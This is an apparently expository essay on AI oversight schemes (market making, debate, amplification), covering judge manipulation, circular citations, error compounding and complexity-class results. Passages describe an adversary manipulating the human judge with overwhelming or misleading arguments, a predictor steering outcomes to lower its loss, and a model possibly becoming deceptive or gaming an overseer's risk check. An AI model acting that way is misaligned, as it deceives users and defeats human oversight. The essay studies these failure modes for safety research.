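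A user who asked this M for the sum would get the right answer half the time. On a yes-or-no question, the same kind of conflict could produce a forecast of 0.50. The user might mistake that for a balanced judgment by H, when H would have been confident either way and only Adv's choice of last argument was uncertain.

### Falsehoods that survive every rebuttal

Even if training produces an M that reports H's settled judgment perfectly, H may still find some falsehoods more convincing than any correction.

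For example, H reads a vivid account of a plane crash near Bali and lowers the probability of choosing Bali to 0.20. Adv then presents the accident statistics, which ought to reassure H but don't. The forecast stays at 0.20, M's loss is as low as it can be, and Adv can earn no more reward. If H had reached 0.20 for good reasons, the forecasts and rewards from that point on would be the same.

Grace's scheme is better protected because the buyer can check every piece of evidence, whereas Adv's arguments may contain claims that H cannot check. Grace also requires at least some chance that the full evidence will change the buyer's mind, which rules out a buyer who never responds to evidence.

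Cross-examination is meant to make up for this, but it is designed to catch statements that Adv knew were false when it made them. The story of the plane crash may be true, in which case questioning the copy of Adv that told it would reveal no contradiction. Questioning would also reveal no contradiction if Adv had made an honest mistake that every version of it shares.

Market making lets H hear more positions than debate does, which helps when one of them contains an argument that would correct H's mistake. But it also gives Adv more chances to find a falsehood that H will never give up, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

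### An argument that ends the discussion

H may also keep a false belief because H has stopped listening, as in Ofer's case of an overwhelmingly manipulative opening argument. If M's prediction starts at 0.30 and the argument leaves H's belief at 0.99, Adv earns 0.69 out of a possible 0.70.

Another commenter gave a cruder example, in which H reads an instruction to run out of the room and obeys, so no later argument has any effect. Someone objected that H does not read Adv's messages while the forecasts are still changing. The reply was that it is enough for M to predict that H would leave.

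That prediction also makes the problem serious after training, because M learns to open at 0.99 and a user then receives the opinion of a manipulated judge without seeing the manipulation. If an equally powerful argument exists for the opposite answer, Adv will eventually switch to it, because moving the forecast from 0.99 to 0.01 earns 0.98. M would then be back in a mixed equilibrium, forecasting a probability between the two.

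Developers could insist that H read every argument before answering, but this would help only if H remained willing to reconsider.

### Stopping rules and questions that outlast training

M's prediction for an unfinished discussion depends partly on when training runs end. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of arguments. M then learns to predict H's opinion at that point, whether or not H has settled. One commenter on *AI safety via market making* worried that this opinion could be essentially random, depending on H's background and psychology. An unsettled opinion would do less harm if H avoided extreme probabilities until the discussion was complete, but most people would find that hard.

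Hubinger had in mind the other rule, continuing until the forecast converges. In practice this needs some tolerance, and a forecast that is still drifting slowly can stay within it. The rule that Gho and colleagues used would end a run after forecasts of 0.30, 0.39 and 0.48, because all three are within 0.2 of each other, even though the forecast was still rising by 0.09 with every argument.

Some questions would also take too long to settle. The commenter suggested that developers might discard those, and asked what M would do if a user later asked one. The commenter gave the example of an educated person in 1690 considering whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have discussed it for centuries since and are still confused about parts of it, such as whether voting is rational and what keeps harmful ideas from spreading under free speech.

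Suppose every question in training settles within 50 arguments. One possible M predicts H's settled judgment, and another predicts what H would think after 60 arguments. Both make the same predictions throughout training, so developers cannot tell from the loss which one they have. On the question from 1690, only the first would have the right target, while the second would give an early opinion as if it were final. A user would have difficulty noticing this, because developers have discarded the Adv that could have tested whether further arguments would change the answer.

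Hubinger regarded the second M as a training failure because it would be optimizing for something other than its intended loss, but agreed that the distinction was murky. Nobody really knew the facts about neural networks that would determine which of the two appeared. Hubinger guessed that M would become deceptive if developers merely scaled up the methods of 2020. If it did not become deceptive, it would probably pursue some odd proxy.

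Even an M that reported H's opinion after some number of arguments might give little weight to very long discussions. Hubinger thought the simplest such model might average H's opinions over possible stopping points, giving less weight to later ones. If the chance of stopping after each argument were 10%, H's opinions after more than 100 arguments would together get about 3 in 100,000 of the total weight.

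The commenter was particularly concerned about decisions that people could not postpone, such as whether to support a new system of government based on AI or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger would prefer to avoid irreversible decisions while the methods are immature, but accepted that this may not be possible. An overseer with transparency tools might also steer training towards the intended M. The result would then depend on the overseer, since the forecasts alone cannot distinguish the two models.

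### Forecasts that change their own outcome

M can affect H's opinion as well as predict it, though the discussion so far has treated M only as an observer. M's forecasts influence which arguments Adv makes, and after training, users read M's answers directly. If H trusted M enough to adopt any answer it gave, every answer would be an accurate prediction, and accuracy would no longer favour the correct answer.

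A note in *AI safety via market making* distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its prediction had no influence. A "Predict-O-Matic" is an imaginary machine that may choose a prediction because making it will cause it to come true. Hubinger wants M to be a counterfactual oracle, and the overseer's check for myopia is partly meant to ensure this.

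Rewarding M for accuracy can also reward it for influencing H, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. M's loss is at least 0.673 if H ends at 0.60, but can be as low as 0.199 if H ends at 0.95. If M could push H from 0.60 to 0.95, it could reduce its loss by about 70%, whatever the correct answer is.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how optimizing for accuracy can cause harm when a forecast affects its own outcome. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one group, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% leads to extra care and so turns out much too high. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is still too low, but the patients then get no extra care and the most deaths result.

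Ordinary gradient descent does not aim for that forecast. In the hospital example, it would move the model's forecast back and forth across the 70% line. Market making similarly adjusts M's forecast to match H's verdict without rewarding M for influencing that verdict. Hudson nevertheless lists several ways models could come to exploit their influence. A model may search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers may select models by some process other than gradient descent. A model trained only on historical data may also behave differently once its forecasts affect events, as M's do when users begin to act on its answers.

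One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the listener might take. This removes the direct influence but lets the forecaster steer the choice of action. Suppose H wants a good holiday, and the true chances are 50% in Bali and 25% in Alaska. An honest forecaster sends H to Bali and has an expected loss of 0.693. A forecaster who falsely puts Bali at 20% sends H to Alaska, where the result is easier to predict, and has an expected loss of only 0.562. Earlier work that Hudson cites proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can solve this problem while treating all outcomes alike.

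Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. H takes the most favourable forecast for each destination and goes to the destination that looks better. If one forecaster puts Bali at 20% while the other honestly gives 50%, H still goes to Bali. The dishonest forecaster's expected loss is 0.916, which is 0.223 worse than its rival's. If both lied about Bali, H would go to Alaska and they would tie, but either could then gain 0.223 by telling the truth. A forecaster no longer gains by sending H somewhere more predictable, because that makes its rival's task easier by the same amount.

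Hudson proves that under this arrangement the listener takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum competition between forecasters can achieve this. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum objective also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, and did so faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive for it.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster that knew more than its rival about Alaska could gain by sending H there. Forecasters also have a weaker incentive to be honest about actions that H does not take.

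Developers could adapt the idea by training two copies of M to compete on the accuracy of their forecasts. Two copies of one model would have much the same information, which fits the assumption in the proof reasonably well. But the forecasts in market making influence H through Adv's arguments, and the number of possible arguments is enormous. Hudson proposes searching large sets of actions by repeatedly halving them, though nobody has tried this on arguments. Competition could remove the copies' incentive to manipulate H, but they would still be predicting H's final verdict. If H believed a falsehood anyway, the copy that predicted this belief would be more accurate.

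## Arguments that rest on the predictor's own answers

Hubinger's design deliberately uses the influence that M's answers can have on H. Adv may quote M's answers to other questions in an argument, and H may accept them as evidence. H then judges with help from M, as in amplification.

Hubinger introduced these citations in reply to Rohin Shah's objection that adding N numbers takes about N steps in market making but only about log₂ N in a debate. For a million numbers, that is 999,999 additions compared with 20 steps.

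### Adding a list by citing M

In Hubinger's solution, H considers only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, Adv may give that number as the sum. For a longer list, Adv may quote M's most probable answer for each half and add the two.

For example, the question might be the sum of the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. M answers 9 for the first half and 22 for the second. Adv quotes both answers, and H checks that 9 + 22 = 31 and answers 31 without looking at the list. If M had forecast 30, the argument would change its forecast and earn Adv a reward. If M already forecasts 31, Adv has nothing to gain, because H won't accept an argument for any other answer. Hubinger had to revise the training procedure to let Adv ask M about other questions, because Adv originally saw only M's forecast on the current one.

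The proof that M ends up with the right sum uses induction on the length of the list. It assumes that M is unexploitable, meaning that no argument H would accept can change M's answer.

1. For a single number, the only argument H accepts gives the correct answer. If M answered anything else, Adv could exploit the mistake, so M must be right.
2. Suppose M is right about every list shorter than N. For a list of N numbers, M's answers for the two halves are then correct, and H can check their total. The only argument H accepts gives the correct sum, so M must be right about this list too.

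M therefore gives the right total before Adv makes any argument, however long the list is. H makes only one small check in each run, but M must learn the answers for the smaller lists during training, so training has to cover many more questions. A list of eight numbers produces 15 questions: eight about single numbers, four about pairs, two about lists of four and one about the whole list. A list of 1,024 numbers produces 2,047.

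Amplification divides a problem in the same way, except that H chooses the sub-questions instead of getting them from Adv. Getting them from Adv could help an H who cannot find a good split, because Adv is rewarded for finding citations that change M's forecast. The summing proof does not demonstrate this benefit, because H decides in advance which arguments to accept and so must already know that halving a list is a sound way to add it up.

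### One wrong half-sum

Suppose M wrongly answers 21 for the second half of the list. Adv cites 9 and 21, H correctly confirms that they add up to 30, and H gives 30 as the verdict. If M had given 31 a probability of 0.90 and 30 a probability of 0.05, its loss would be 3.00, compared with 0.11 if H had answered 31. Training then pushes M away from 31, the right answer. Shah worried that trusting answers H cannot verify would make such harmful corrections much more common.

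Under H's rules, Adv can correct the mistake only in a run about the second half. There it can cite 14 as the sum of 5 and 9, and 8 as the sum of 2 and 6. H checks that these add up to 22, and M learns the correct half-sum. When the whole list next comes up, Adv's citations lead to 31 again. Correct answers have to spread from questions that H can check directly to the larger questions that depend on them. Hubinger suggested that training should sometimes switch to the cited sub-questions, perhaps favouring those where more training would help most.

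H could also use less rigid rules and put more trust in M's answers to simpler questions, as another commenter proposed. Suppose Adv argues for 30 by appending a ninth number, 5, to the list, quoting M's wrong answer of 35 for the longer list, and subtracting the 5. On the next turn, Adv could quote M's answer of 25 for the first seven numbers and add the last number, 6, to get 31. An H who knows that a partly trained M does better on shorter lists should prefer the second argument.

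In a debate, the opponent can find the mistake for H to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of debate in which Alice writes out every intermediate result and Bob points to one that does not follow. For the eight numbers, Alice would write all 15 sums. If she wrote 21 for the second half, Bob would point to it, and H would need to read only that sum and the two it should follow from, 14 and 8.

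In their formal version, every intermediate result is a single bit, and H reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to judge a computation of s steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Alice still has to write out the whole computation. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. In Hubinger's summing procedure, H accepts no objections to a cited answer, so nobody can point out an error in it, as Bob would, during a run about the whole list.

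### Claims that justify each other

The induction works because every cited question is smaller than the question it helps to answer, so the citations eventually lead to something H can check. Market making alone does not guarantee this.

Shah gave an example with two false equations. When the question is 8 − 5, Adv argues that the answer is 2 because M's answer to 2 + 5 is 8. When the question is 2 + 5, Adv argues that the answer is 8 because M's answer to 8 − 5 is 2. These errors are obvious, so Shah asked readers to imagine equations so long that H could check the rearrangement but not the result. H would then accept both arguments, and because M's answers would match H's verdicts, the errors would not raise M's loss.

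The same thing can happen in HCH, the idealised tree of humans consulting one another. In Shah's example, one person receives the question "what is 100 + 100?" and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100. The third cannot consult anyone else and guesses 150, which the others pass back as the answer. Making the chain longer does not help if people keep switching between the same two questions. The people further down do not know what the first person was asked, so they cannot notice that they are repeating the original question.

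Hubinger agreed that amplification also needs sub-questions that are smaller. Otherwise, training could settle on any of several consistent sets of answers, and whatever process selected one would strongly influence the final result.

How easily H can prevent circles depends on the subject. When the question is a sum, H can insist that each sub-question be about a shorter list. But whether H would enjoy Bali may depend on what H likes in a holiday, and the best evidence of that may be whether H enjoys places like Bali, so neither question is obviously smaller. Hubinger thought that H could, at least in theory, put the sub-questions in a suitable order for any claim that a computer can settle. Shah replied that a real H would not manage it, just as nobody can write down a perfect reward even if one exists in theory.

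Shah also suggested that the problem might not matter in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and the false answer would survive only if M were wrong in the same way on all of them. Shah and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments.

Debate is partly protected against circular arguments because H sees a complete line of argument, so a debater can point out a circle if it is short enough to fit. For longer circles, another commenter proposed that debaters lose some of their score each time they recurse (take the debate deeper into a claim). H would trust a claim only if both debaters accepted it or one of them proved it.

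Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each deeper step deducts 0.1 from the debater who takes it. An honest debater whose argument reaches a checkable fact in three steps can give up 0.3 points and still net 0.7 by winning. A debater with a circular argument can keep taking steps until the debate reaches its limit, but never proves anything and loses. If neither debater takes a step, H sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither. The honest debater does not have to give up points to expose the circle. The same rule handles arguments that branch forever without reaching a checkable fact.

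The payments stop a circular argument from beating a finite one, but when neither side has a finite argument, the result is a draw. Another participant still worried that clever debaters would use circular arguments at all. One reason to trust debate is that its arguments might follow the branches of an HCH tree, so anyone who trusted HCH could also trust debate. That reason would no longer hold if debaters used circular arguments.

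### How errors compound

Even when every citation leads to a smaller question, M will sometimes be wrong. Suppose each of the 15 questions about the eight numbers has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, and any error carries over into the larger sums. M is right about a single number 99% of the time. Its answer for a pair depends on three questions, so it is right 97.0% of the time. It is right 93.2% of the time for four numbers and 86.0% of the time (0.99¹⁵) for all eight.

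A list of 1,000 numbers involves 1,999 questions. The chance that M answers all of them correctly is 0.99¹⁹⁹⁹, or about two in a billion. To get back to 86%, M could get only about one question in 13,000 wrong.

The total can occasionally be right by luck, because two mistakes may cancel out. Random variation between training runs is also less harmful than these figures suggest, because Adv cites M's most probable answer, which may be correct even if some runs pushed M the wrong way. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that a supervised model can remove unsystematic errors from its training data but cannot otherwise go beyond it. An error that M makes consistently does more harm, because Adv may cite it in every larger question that depends on that answer.

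Repetition is one way to reduce the risk. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest asking several people or rephrasing a question, then taking the majority answer. If M could give three independent answers to each question, each right 99% of the time, the majority would be right 99.97% of the time. The chance of getting all 1,999 questions right would rise to 55%, and five answers per question would raise it to 98%.

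Real answers are unlikely to be independent, though. A model may make the same mistake however someone words the question, and a second person may share the first person's bias. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that biases in human judgment are highly correlated over time and between judges. It adds that most computations in practice have at least one step where a mistake can ruin the whole computation. For example, people usually have to interpret a question before they gather evidence, and extra evidence does not help if they have misunderstood the question.

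H's own errors build up more slowly in a debate. When the debate is about the sum of 1,024 numbers, H checks ten additions and one number along a single path. If each check is right 99% of the time, all 11 are right about 90% of the time. But the debaters must know which path leads to the mistake, and some arguments contain errors that neither side can efficiently locate.

### What the methods could solve in theory

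Complexity theory offers a way to compare how far these methods could extend H's abilities. A complexity class is a set of problems that computers can solve within a limit on time, memory or another resource, and that limit depends on the question's length. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, so doubling the length might multiply the time by four or eight. Exponential time can double with each extra symbol.

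Irving and colleagues introduced this comparison by replacing H with a polynomial-time algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a model supplies a solution for H to check, together they can solve the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are short and quick to check.

A debate goes further because one side has to answer the other. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can say something that persuades H whatever Bob replies. With more statements, the condition for Alice to win is:

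there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H accepts (q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the others. If the number of statements can grow polynomially, optimal debaters can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game, and H only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

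Hubinger extended the comparison to other methods in July 2020 in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. A method accesses a class if, for every problem in that class, H has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. An optimal model has the lowest possible loss given H's strategy. The definition sets no limit on the model's computing power, and H may consult the model during training without the model's time counting toward H's. These were the results by the end of that month.

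| Class | Problems in the class | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | Direct imitation of H |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time | Market making and imitative amplification |
| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
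| R | Some program always reaches the correct yes-or-no answer eventually | Market making or amplification with pointers to unlimited text |

Each class in the table contains all the classes above it. The results are lower bounds, so a method may be able to do more than the table shows.

The result for market making depends on letting Adv cite M. Without citations, Adv must fit everything H needs into a polynomial-length text that H can check unaided. Shah therefore compared that version to NP, which PSPACE contains. In this comparison, citing M moves market making from below basic debate to above it.

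A computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps shows how citations reach EXP. Nobody could write out all the steps, but a number of at most 31 digits identifies each one, so Adv and H can discuss what is in any memory cell after any step. The answer depends on only a few facts about the previous step, which Adv can cite from M. H applies one rule of the computation to check that the answer follows from those facts. The induction is the same as for sums, but on the number of steps instead of the length of the list.

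Hubinger at first showed only that amplification accesses PSPACE. In that proof, H passed the computer's entire memory to M at every step, so the memory had to be small enough for H to copy. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that H could ask about one memory cell at a time instead. Hubinger was already preparing a similar proof, which showed that amplification accesses EXP.

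Cross-examination also helps when a debater is vague about something too large to show H. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The opponent asks a saved copy of the debater whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, the count of two is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it does, the count of two is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

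For a problem in NEXP, the proposed solution may be exponentially long. The opponent can ask saved copies of the debater about any part of it, and their answers cannot depend on how the debate has gone since they were saved. This effectively commits the debater to one complete solution that H never reads. The commitment is needed because a NEXP problem may have many possible solutions, and the debater's answers must all describe the same one. The EXP proof for market making does not need it, because each step of an ordinary computation has only one correct result.

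### Pointers to unlimited text

A pointer is a short reference to a stored text, which may itself contain pointers. H can use a pointer to read or change one small part of a text too long to read in full. The result for R assumes that the stored text can be of any length and that H can handle any pointer to it in a fixed time.

Any problem in R has a program that always stops with an answer of yes or no. At each moment, H can describe the program's position by its current state, the symbol it is reading, and two pointers to the rest of its memory, one on each side. H can then work out the next step without reading the whole memory. Asked what the program's final answer will be, H listens to only two kinds of argument:

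1. The final answer is yes (or no) because the next step ends the program with that answer.
2. The final answer is yes (or no) because the next step leads to a new position, and M predicts that answer from there.

If the program has one step left, H can check the answer directly, so an unexploitable M must be right. If it has two steps left, H checks the first, and M is already right about the second. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. For the original question, Adv cites M's prediction from the program's starting position. Amplification reaches R similarly, with H working out one step and asking M about the rest.

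The proof works only if the program eventually stops. If the program ran forever, every citation would lead to another citation, and H would never reach a last step to check. As with circular arguments, M's predictions could then agree with each other without being right.

Irving explains that in a related protocol, where two debaters share pointers, the judge's work stays polynomial even though the debaters may need unlimited time to prepare. A dishonest debater also cannot force an honest one to do much more work than an honest opponent would. But Irving considers the pointer construction unrealistic because no computer has unlimited memory. He also suspects that R is the wrong result for market making given practical obstacles such as limited human data, though he has no formal model of this.

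### What the results mean for real models

The main objection to these results is that they describe optimal models, which nobody can build. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that real machines can solve only problems in P within a reasonable time. If PSPACE contains harder problems, as most computer scientists believe, no real model can play optimally in these schemes. An argument that optimal models are safe would then not show that any real model is safe.

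Another commenter replied that results about optimal models are still useful, because people have more confidence in a learning algorithm if they know it would reach the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. Hubinger accepted that the arguments do not automatically apply to real models, for which he said developers would need other guarantees. He regarded the proofs as something like analogies that help people judge how powerful the methods are in theory.

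Irving and colleagues had also called their results "analogies only". They hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest, sometimes missing arguments but not deliberately misleading H. They said this hope was far from a solid argument and that the outcome depends heavily on H and the instructions H receives.

Replacing H with an algorithm also leaves out much about people. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. One commenter could solve a small logic puzzle from a class thought to be harder than P, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. The same commenter found the original debate proof more convincing than Hubinger's, because people expect debate to work in practice by narrowing down a disagreement. Few people expect a useful assistant to work by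 citing its own answers about each step of a simulated computer.

An optimal model can also give correct answers that H cannot verify. Suppose one M gives 31 as the sum of the eight numbers and another gives 30. H can trust the first answer if H knows that the first M is unexploitable. Checking one addition cannot establish this, because the second M may also be consistent at that step, giving half-sums of 9 and 21, which add up to 30. If debate were credited only with answers that H could verify without relying on optimal play, it would reach NP rather than PSPACE. Under the proofs, whether H should trust an answer therefore depends on whether training has reached the optimum. Nobody has shown how to establish that for market making, and its training may not converge.

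### When the steps depend on human judgment

A well-known theorem seems to make debate's second model unnecessary. Under this theorem, a single powerful but untrusted model, called a prover, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The judge asks a series of partly random questions, and a lying prover is very unlikely to get through them undetected.

In a 2025 post, Geoffrey Irving explained why this theorem does not transfer to human judges. The proof rewrites the judge's procedure as algebra and evaluates it at values that would never come up in an ordinary run. Nobody can do this to human judgment, because we can ask a person whether a contract is fair, but we have no formula for their answer that we could evaluate at other values. In complexity theory, an oracle is something that answers questions without revealing how it works. A result relativises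 if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle.

Irving proposed that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle. The single-prover theorem does not relativise, but debate's PSPACE result does, because it relies only on two players making opposing choices, and H can consult an oracle before choosing the winner. The results for cross-examination and for debate with pointers also relativise. Hubinger's induction for market making should too, since H carries out each step directly and a step could be a human judgment. Irving called the test a heuristic and said that passing it is not enough, because the shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not of machine intuition.

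When debate does work with an oracle, it can greatly reduce the number of judgments H has to make. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) report in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that a suitable debate can reduce that number to a constant, however many human judgments the original computation required.

Chen and colleagues asked when one model would be enough. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle. If a result depends on 1,000 human judgments and a single error would change it, H has to check all of them. Checking 20 at random would miss the error 98% of the time.

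They then show that a single model can be enough if the computation is robust, so that a small fraction of wrong answers does not change the result. Suppose at least 5% of the 1,000 judgments would have to be wrong to change it. If that many were wrong, there would be less than a 5% chance that H would check 60 randomly chosen judgments and find no errors. The full method also has to stop the model from lying about which questions the computation includes, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. A second result covers oracles with a particular algebraic structure, such as a database converted into a suitable polynomial.

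A long sum is not robust, because any wrong number changes the total. A few random checks are not enough for computations like this, so an opponent that can point to the mistake is most useful here. A false answer from M that Adv cites also does the most damage in these computations.

All these proofs assume that the full computation would give a good answer if people could carry it out. Irving describes this as the assumption behind the complexity models of debate, which look for a way to skip most of the steps. In another comment, he divides the safety of debate and amplification into two questions: whether the full computation would still be safe with small changes, and whether training produces something close to it. People know that adding up half-sums gives the right total, but nobody has a procedure that is sure to choose a good economic policy, even with unlimited time. If the people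 answering the sub-questions share a bias, the full computation may be wrong even before a model learns to shorten it.

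## Debate with an amplified human as judge

A debate leaves H only a few steps to check, but H may be unable to do even that. Hubinger's other design therefore makes Amp(H, M) the judge, so that H can consult copies of M before deciding who won. In the interview with Filan, Beth Barnes gave a reason for wanting such a judge: an overseer who knew everything the model knows could supervise it adequately. Copies of M are the obvious source of that knowledge.

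### Who gets the help

In the simpler variant, only the judge has help, and ordinary copies of M argue. Paul Christiano described something close to this in a 2018 online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues. M gives two answers to a question, H compares them by asking M sub-questions, and M learns to give answers that H is likely to prefer. Christiano called this very similar to debate, apart from the purpose of the sub-answers. In debate, if H asks about the price of flights, a debater does best by giving a figure that helps its own side. In Christiano's setup, M has to answer as though the price of flights were the original question, because its sub-answers are scored in the same way during training, with H comparing its figure to a rival one, again with M's help.

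In the other variant, which Hubinger published in February 2020, the debaters are also assisted humans. H writes the arguments for both sides with help from copies of M and then, again with help, judges the result. This gives M human arguments to imitate. When copies of M write the arguments instead, there are no human arguments to compare them with, so M learns only from wins and losses.

The choice affects what training produces. The judge-only variant resembles what Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, in which M is trained to earn the approval of Amp(H, M) instead of copying it. Even perfect training would not generally turn that M into HCH. It would produce a tree in which humans alternate with models trained to win their approval. Those models might produce ideas that no person would have had, or ideas that sound convincing but are useless. Hubinger thinks it would be quite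 difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree.

### Hubinger's procedure

One round of training in the February 2020 version goes like this:

1. Draw a question from the training set.
2. Ask Amp(H, M) for the next argument, given the question and everything said so far. The argument should include an answer to the question.
3. Add the argument to the text, with a record of how H and M produced it. The record must be detailed enough for later inspection with transparency tools.
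4. Ask Amp(H, M) whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, return to step 2.
5. Ask Amp(H, M) whether the even-numbered arguments were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones.
6. Train M on the outcome of the debate, on a penalty for catastrophic behaviour, and on the distance between M's own answers and those of Amp(H, M).

The M that helps H is a saved copy, which developers update regularly to match the model in training.

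Suppose the question is whether H, who will post a passport application on 20 January, can fly to Bali on 10 February.

| What H has to produce | Sub-questions for copies of M | H's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | How long does the fastest passport service take? | Yes. It takes two weeks, so the passport comes on 3 February. |
| Second argument | Do the two weeks include the post? How slow is the post? | No. Post adds five days each way, so the passport comes on 13 February. |
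| Third argument | Is there a faster way to send it? | Yes. Express post takes one day each way, so the passport comes on 5 February. |
| Verdict | Does the passport office accept express post? Does it also return passports that way? | The side arguing "yes" was more helpful. |

The last row shows how an assisted judge can find a relevant fact that neither side mentioned. If a copy of M replied that the office returns passports only by ordinary post, the whole process would take 20 days and the passport would arrive on 9 February. H could still fly, but with one day to spare instead of five. In the judge-only variant, H would ask only the sub-questions in this row, and M would write the three arguments directly.

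Assisting everyone takes more of H's time. The passport debate needs seven answers from Amp(H, M): three arguments, three decisions about whether to stop, and the verdict. A fixed-length debate in which only the judge is assisted needs one. Hubinger's procedure therefore lets M sometimes answer in H's place, and the overview suggests doing so more often when M is confident. If M answered nine times out of ten, H would give an average of 0.7 of the seven answers. Replacing H is risky when M is confident but wrong, because H would then be least likely to answer.

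The procedure is also harder to test with people standing in for the model. Barnes pointed out that acting out an HCH tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, because nobody in the tree is allowed to know what the others know. An ordinary debate takes two debaters and a judge. If people also answered the sub-questions in the passport example, the experiment would need a new person for each sub-question.

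### The combined loss

Hubinger suggests several ways of putting the three training signals together. With a weighted sum, the loss has this form:

M's loss = w × distance − (1 − w) × reward + c × risk

The distance measures how far M's answers are from those of Amp(H, M) to the same questions. The reward is positive for the winning side and negative for the losing side, for example +1 and −1. The risk is Amp(H, M)'s estimate of the probability that M would behave catastrophically. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and c sets how heavily the risk counts.

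M plays two roles here, and an answer can do well in one and badly in the other. The distance depends on what M would say in place of the assisted human. The reward also depends on how well M advises that human, because Hubinger treats M's answers to H's sub-questions as moves that earn whatever reward H later gets.

Suppose a change to M's behaviour would make its advice win 60% of debates against the previous version instead of 50%. The average reward rises from 0 to 0.2. The change also increases the distance from 0.1 to 0.3, because the winning arguments are unlike anything H would write alone. If the risk stays the same, the change lowers the combined loss when w is below 0.5 and raises it when w is above 0.5.

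Developers could instead maximise the reward while keeping the distance below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.2, they would reject this change however many debates it won. Hubinger also mentions a third possibility, making the distance part of the reward.

The safety of such a limit depends on how distance is measured. Changing "3 February" to "13 February" adds one character but reverses the answer to the passport question. A measure based on wording would assign almost no distance to this change, but it might heavily penalize a correct answer in unfamiliar language. Hubinger says safety under such a limit depends both on the measure and on whether HCH remains safe after small deviations.

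The risk penalty may teach M to satisfy the inspector without making M any safer. The overview warns that training directly on an overseer's estimate could make the model's workings harder to understand.

### Moving between amplification and debate

The weight w is the first of two controls. Setting it to 1 leaves only imitation and the risk penalty, and setting it to 0 leaves only debate. Hubinger prefers to start with a mixture and gradually reduce the weight on the reward, so that training ends as amplification.

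Debate could still be useful early on, even if developers mean to phase it out. Christiano thought its main advantage was in choosing which sub-questions to train on. Suppose M's answer depends on a tree of questions that splits in two ten times, and one of the 1,024 questions at the bottom has a wrong answer. If training follows a random branch at each split, it reaches the error about once in 1,024 runs. A debater who knows where the error is can lead H to it in ten steps every time.

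Christiano also doubted that imitation alone would be enough, because copying an expert exactly is generally harder than doing the expert's task. A robot that approximately copies the motion of picking up a glass may fail to pick it up. This supports Shah's case for combining imitation with a reward.

It is less clear that M would keep what it had learned from debate once the reward was gone. Hubinger says this requires that doing well at the rewarded task go together with imitating HCH well. He thinks debate could be a good candidate because a person judges it and it takes place in language. But later imitation would remove any tricks M had learned from debate that no assisted human would use, along with any sound arguments that no assisted human would have thought of.

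The second control is how soon the debate stops. If every debate ends after one argument, that argument goes unopposed and M just learns to imitate the assisted human. The longer debates run, the closer the scheme comes to ordinary debate. Since Amp(H, M) decides when to stop, Hubinger expects debates to be short when amplification gives good answers and longer when it doesn't.

This works only if the assisted human can tell a good answer from a bad one. In the passport example, H might be satisfied with the first argument, that two weeks from 20 January is 3 February, well before the flight. H would then end the debate without learning about the extra ten days in the post. The opponent is most useful when H is confidently mistaken, but that is also when H is most likely to stop the debate before the opponent speaks. Developers could avoid this by requiring at least one reply, or by continuing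 a random share of the debates that H wanted to end.

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the opposite concern, that a weak Amp(H, M) might never be satisfied and the debate would never end. Capping the number of arguments would solve that, but the judge would then give its final verdict while still in doubt.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training on debates with one, two and three turns, where the third turn let the first debater answer the second's criticism. Three turns with a deliberately weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as two turns with the standard judge. By contrast, *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that in studies up to 2024, further turns did not help when the judge and the debaters had the same knowledge.

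The two findings are compatible if later turns mainly help a judge who is well behind the debaters. Good helpers would narrow that gap, so an assisted judge might need fewer turns, as Hubinger assumes in his stopping rule. Nobody has tested this with Hubinger's procedure.

### What each end guarantees

Training M by imitation alone leads towards HCH, and developers can choose and instruct the people in the HCH tree with safety in mind. The guarantee is only that M would resemble HCH, and HCH might still be wrong.

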